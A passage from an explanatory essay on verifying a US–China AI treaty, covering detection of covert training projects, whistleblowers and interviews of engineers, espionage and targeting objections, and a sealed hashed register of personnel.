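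Researchers in a secret laboratory would still need more chips to test whether a new method worked at a large scale. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would make the laboratory's discoveries harder to use, though it would not find the laboratory. A state with a large hidden data center could avoid the review, and Scher regards such centers as the most difficult challenge.

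AI companies are also automating their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A covert project would then need fewer engineers, so fewer people could reveal it. Scher adds that once AI can do the research, a violator needs only computing power. Exit controls on engineers would matter less at that point, because the remaining witnesses would be the officials who gave the orders and the people who built and ran the data center.

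People remain useful for detecting attempts to defeat monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues observe that a state would need staff to find a flaw in a device, tamper with it or alter a chip's design. One academic they interviewed thought the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. If inspectors could reach these researchers, they might be able to offer nearly all of them a chance to report such work.

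### The state's objection

A government can object that all these measures would help foreign spies. A register would tell them whom to recruit, and an interview would give them access to that person. Offering asylum would encourage the country's best engineers to leave. A hostile state might also use the register to choose whom to kill, and Iran can cite the killing of its own nuclear scientists.

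Researchers who propose these checks recognize that states may resist them. Harack and colleagues warn that even the location of an important person's home or workplace may be a security secret. They also think a state would never agree to thorough interviews where the stakes were high, because an engineer could accidentally reveal something damaging. Scher and colleagues admit that governments may see cash rewards for whistleblowers as paying citizens to betray their country.

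Espionage is the easiest of these dangers to reduce. Both sides can agree on a list of permitted questions, as Baker and colleagues recommend. Employees could then tell their government if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets. This protects the state without an official in the room, but it also gives the state a legitimate reason to ask employees what happened there. No rule can stop an inspector from noticing that an engineer looks unhappy and passing the name to a colleague in intelligence.

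The treaty could limit poaching by barring companies in the inspectors' countries from hiring interviewees for several years, so that engineers couldn't use an interview to get a higher-paying job there. It could also restrict asylum to people who provide credible evidence of a violation, which is close to how the draft agreement defines the whistleblowers it protects.

Targeting is the most serious objection because killings are irreversible. A complete official register with each person's role would be far more useful to an attacker than a collection of author lists that misidentifies some people. That holds even though many of the names are already public and the register does not need home addresses, photographs or daily routines.

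A sealed register might satisfy both sides. Harack and colleagues describe a similar method for the locations of sensitive sites. The state would combine each entry with a secret random number to produce a short code, and give inspectors only the codes. Nobody could work out a name from a code. If an inspector later asked about a particular engineer, the state would reveal that entry, and the inspector could confirm that it matched a code received years earlier. This would prove that the state had not altered the entry, but not that the list was complete. Inspectors would also need to open some entries at random and ask about people they had identified independently.

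The draft agreement makes the objection needlessly harder to answer. It requires the technical body to protect confidential information, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including declarations and inspection results. Both countries would use this material in verification efforts built on their own intelligence services. A Chinese official would therefore be right to assume that anything in an open register would reach the CIA.

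American officials would have the same worry about China's Ministry of State Security, because the draft has both countries conduct interviews. Engineers at American AI companies know secrets worth billions of dollars, and their employers would not want a Chinese interviewer to question them in private. This shared fear could help negotiators, since each government would want the safeguards the other demanded for its own engineers, but it could also lead them to drop interviews altogether.
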